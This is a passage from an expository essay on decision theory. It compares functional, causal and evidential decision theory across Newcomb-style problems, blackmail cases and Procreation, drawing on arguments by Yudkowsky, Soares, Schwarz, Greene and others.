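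Transparent boxes bring out this second difference. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor fills the larger box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent will take both boxes if she finds the larger one empty. FDT then compares two possible outputs for the case in which she sees a million:

| Output on seeing a full box | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
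|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Box full: $1,000,000 | Box empty: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Box empty: $1,000 | Box full: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

She therefore leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor foresaw this and probably showed her an empty box. She does not think her act changes the past, and even if she is almost certain that she will take only one box, this does not tempt her to take both.

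FDT differs from EDT in more than its treatment of transparent boxes, as a case from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein shows. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only in two cases: you have no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or you have termites and will not pay. You receive the letter. EDT recommends paying, because if you pay after getting the letter, you certainly have no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because your decision affects only whether you get a letter.

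If the chance of termites is 1%, someone disposed to pay loses $10,990 on average, and someone disposed to refuse loses $10,000. Before the letter arrives, an EDT agent would like to bind herself to refuse. She also refuses if she follows Meacham's evidential rule, which evaluates strategies using her initial beliefs.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that compares whole plans, each giving an act for every possible observation, but they say this makes no difference in the cases they discuss. They also admit that FDT lacks a basic piece of theory. A mathematical procedure's output is necessary, so an agent who imagines a different output is imagining something impossible. Nobody has a method for reasoning about impossible suppositions that is as good as CDT's methods for working out what an intervention would change.

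Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why this could be a serious problem. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, supposing that FDT recommended taking both boxes would imply both that the opaque box was empty and that it held a million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false, and that an FDT agent only needs to know how a predictor's forecast would change. Schwarz suggests that, instead of supposing something impossible, the agent suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act, which would make FDT more like Fisher's theory.

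### The three cases compared

Below are the main rules' recommendations, assuming that the agent has no earlier decision to make in the first two problems and that the resolute chooser made her resolution before the forecast.

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, larger one full | Adversarial Offer with opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Pay the fee |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Refuse the fee, buy nothing |
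| Resolute choice | One box | One box | Refuse the fee, buy nothing |
| Policy-CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse the fee, buy a box |
| Cohesive theory, evidential | One box | One box | Refuse the fee, buy nothing |
| FDT | One box | One box | Refuse the fee, buy nothing |

The resolute chooser does well only because she made her resolution in time. If she first hears of the seller on Monday and ranks her plans by CDT's formula, she buys a box, as policy-CDT recommends. The result depends on whether her rule treats a plan as influencing, or as evidence about, a forecast already made, and a rule can evaluate whole plans without doing either.

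The rules divide further in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. She could not have made a resolution in time, and she made no decision early enough to matter under policy-CDT, so both rules recommend taking two boxes. FDT and the evidential cohesive theory still recommend taking one.

### Newcomb's Revenge and the meaning of "fair"

In Schwarz's problem "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts a million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such problems exist and that no theory does best in all of them. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge is not fair in this sense, because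 its outcome depends on what she would do in a different problem.

Schwarz thinks this standard favours FDT from the start. A causalist can say that Newcomb's original problem is also unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. An evidentialist who interprets "depends" evidentially will find that EDT often does better than FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that they cannot yet state their standard precisely. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment is based only on acts.

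Meacham's rule can handle the Revenge without any standard of fairness. A comprehensive strategy covers both problems, so its value includes what a one-boxer loses to the demon. If the agent initially thinks the Revenge more likely than the original problem, and the prizes are equal, she should take both boxes in the original under this rule. An FDT agent who expected to meet the demon would reason similarly, because the demon's forecast depends on her procedure too. However, the rule departs greatly from separability, because what the agent should do with the boxes in front of her depends on how likely she was to meet a demon who may never appear.

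### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

Schwarz's other objections concern what FDT recommends to someone who is already in trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a victim's secret unless he pays her $1,000. Publication would cost him $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. She therefore blackmails CDT and EDT agents, who would pay, but if she is a perfect predictor, she never blackmails an FDT agent, who would refuse.

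Schwarz considers an extremely reliable but imperfect blackmailer who misjudges a man who follows FDT. The man now faces ruin, which he could prevent by paying $1, and nobody will ever blackmail him again. Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but this man has been, and he cannot change that now. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

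Suppose the blackmailer is wrong equally often about people who would pay and people who would refuse, and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. FDT then recommends refusing to pay $1 only if she is wrong less than about one time in a million. If she demands $1,000, the limit is about one in a thousand, so an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time. FDT therefore recommends accepting ruin over a dollar only when people who would refuse are almost never blackmailed. This makes the policy reasonable, but it doesn't help the rare refuser who is blackmailed anyway, and separability implies that we should advise him based on his present situation.

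In Schwarz's example Procreation, FDT leaves its followers worse off without any threat. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a CDT agent in his position has none and is happier. One reader of the post replied that the case is impossible, because if every generation reasons the same way, there must be a first ancestor who had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant a father who only probably followed FDT, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better in that case.

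### Success as the standard

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though you had. A causalist who appeals to control will accept that the commitment can be rational but deny that this makes the behavior rational without it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that their argument is persuasive because people who act as they would have committed themselves to act tend to get rich.

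Greene gives the fullest defence of judging theories by results. He wants decision theorists to work like researchers testing a drug, who find out what a treatment does before looking for the principles behind it. He takes the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on games. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". Standard game theory gives neither person a reason to prefer one answer, so they should match half of the time. In experiments, a large majority say "heads", so pairs match much more often. Schelling concluded that if a rule lets people do better than chance, it is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

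For a fair test of decision theories, Greene requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and that the rewards not refer to the theory an agent follows. A demon killing everyone who follows CDT is no more evidence against CDT than poisoning patients who take a flu drug is evidence against the drug. The condition on rewards is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition. It allows Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon there responds to what people would do with two boxes, not to their theory. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every test that meets these requirements.

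Greene finds none of the rules of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham entirely satisfactory, and thinks FDT might solve the problem of dates in Meacham's rule. But his own test does not support FDT when the prediction is made before the agent is born. In that case, adopting a decision theory cannot affect the prediction, so he says that comparing one-boxers with two-boxers would measure the success of whatever produces the agents, not the agents' rationality.

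Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tests the appeal to results in a simulation where FDT competes directly with other theories, and also reports that FDT performs well in classical games. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is to take many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, and see which theory gets the better result in each. By that test, people who pay the blackmailer and take both transparent boxes do better. He concedes that he cannot prove his test is the right one. Greene would say that he is testing theories and Schwarz is testing acts.

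Schwarz also doubts that we need a new theory to get the benefits of cooperation. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a woman and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse by her standards than confessing, and it is better if the clone stays silent too. Similarly, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care what happens to others. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.
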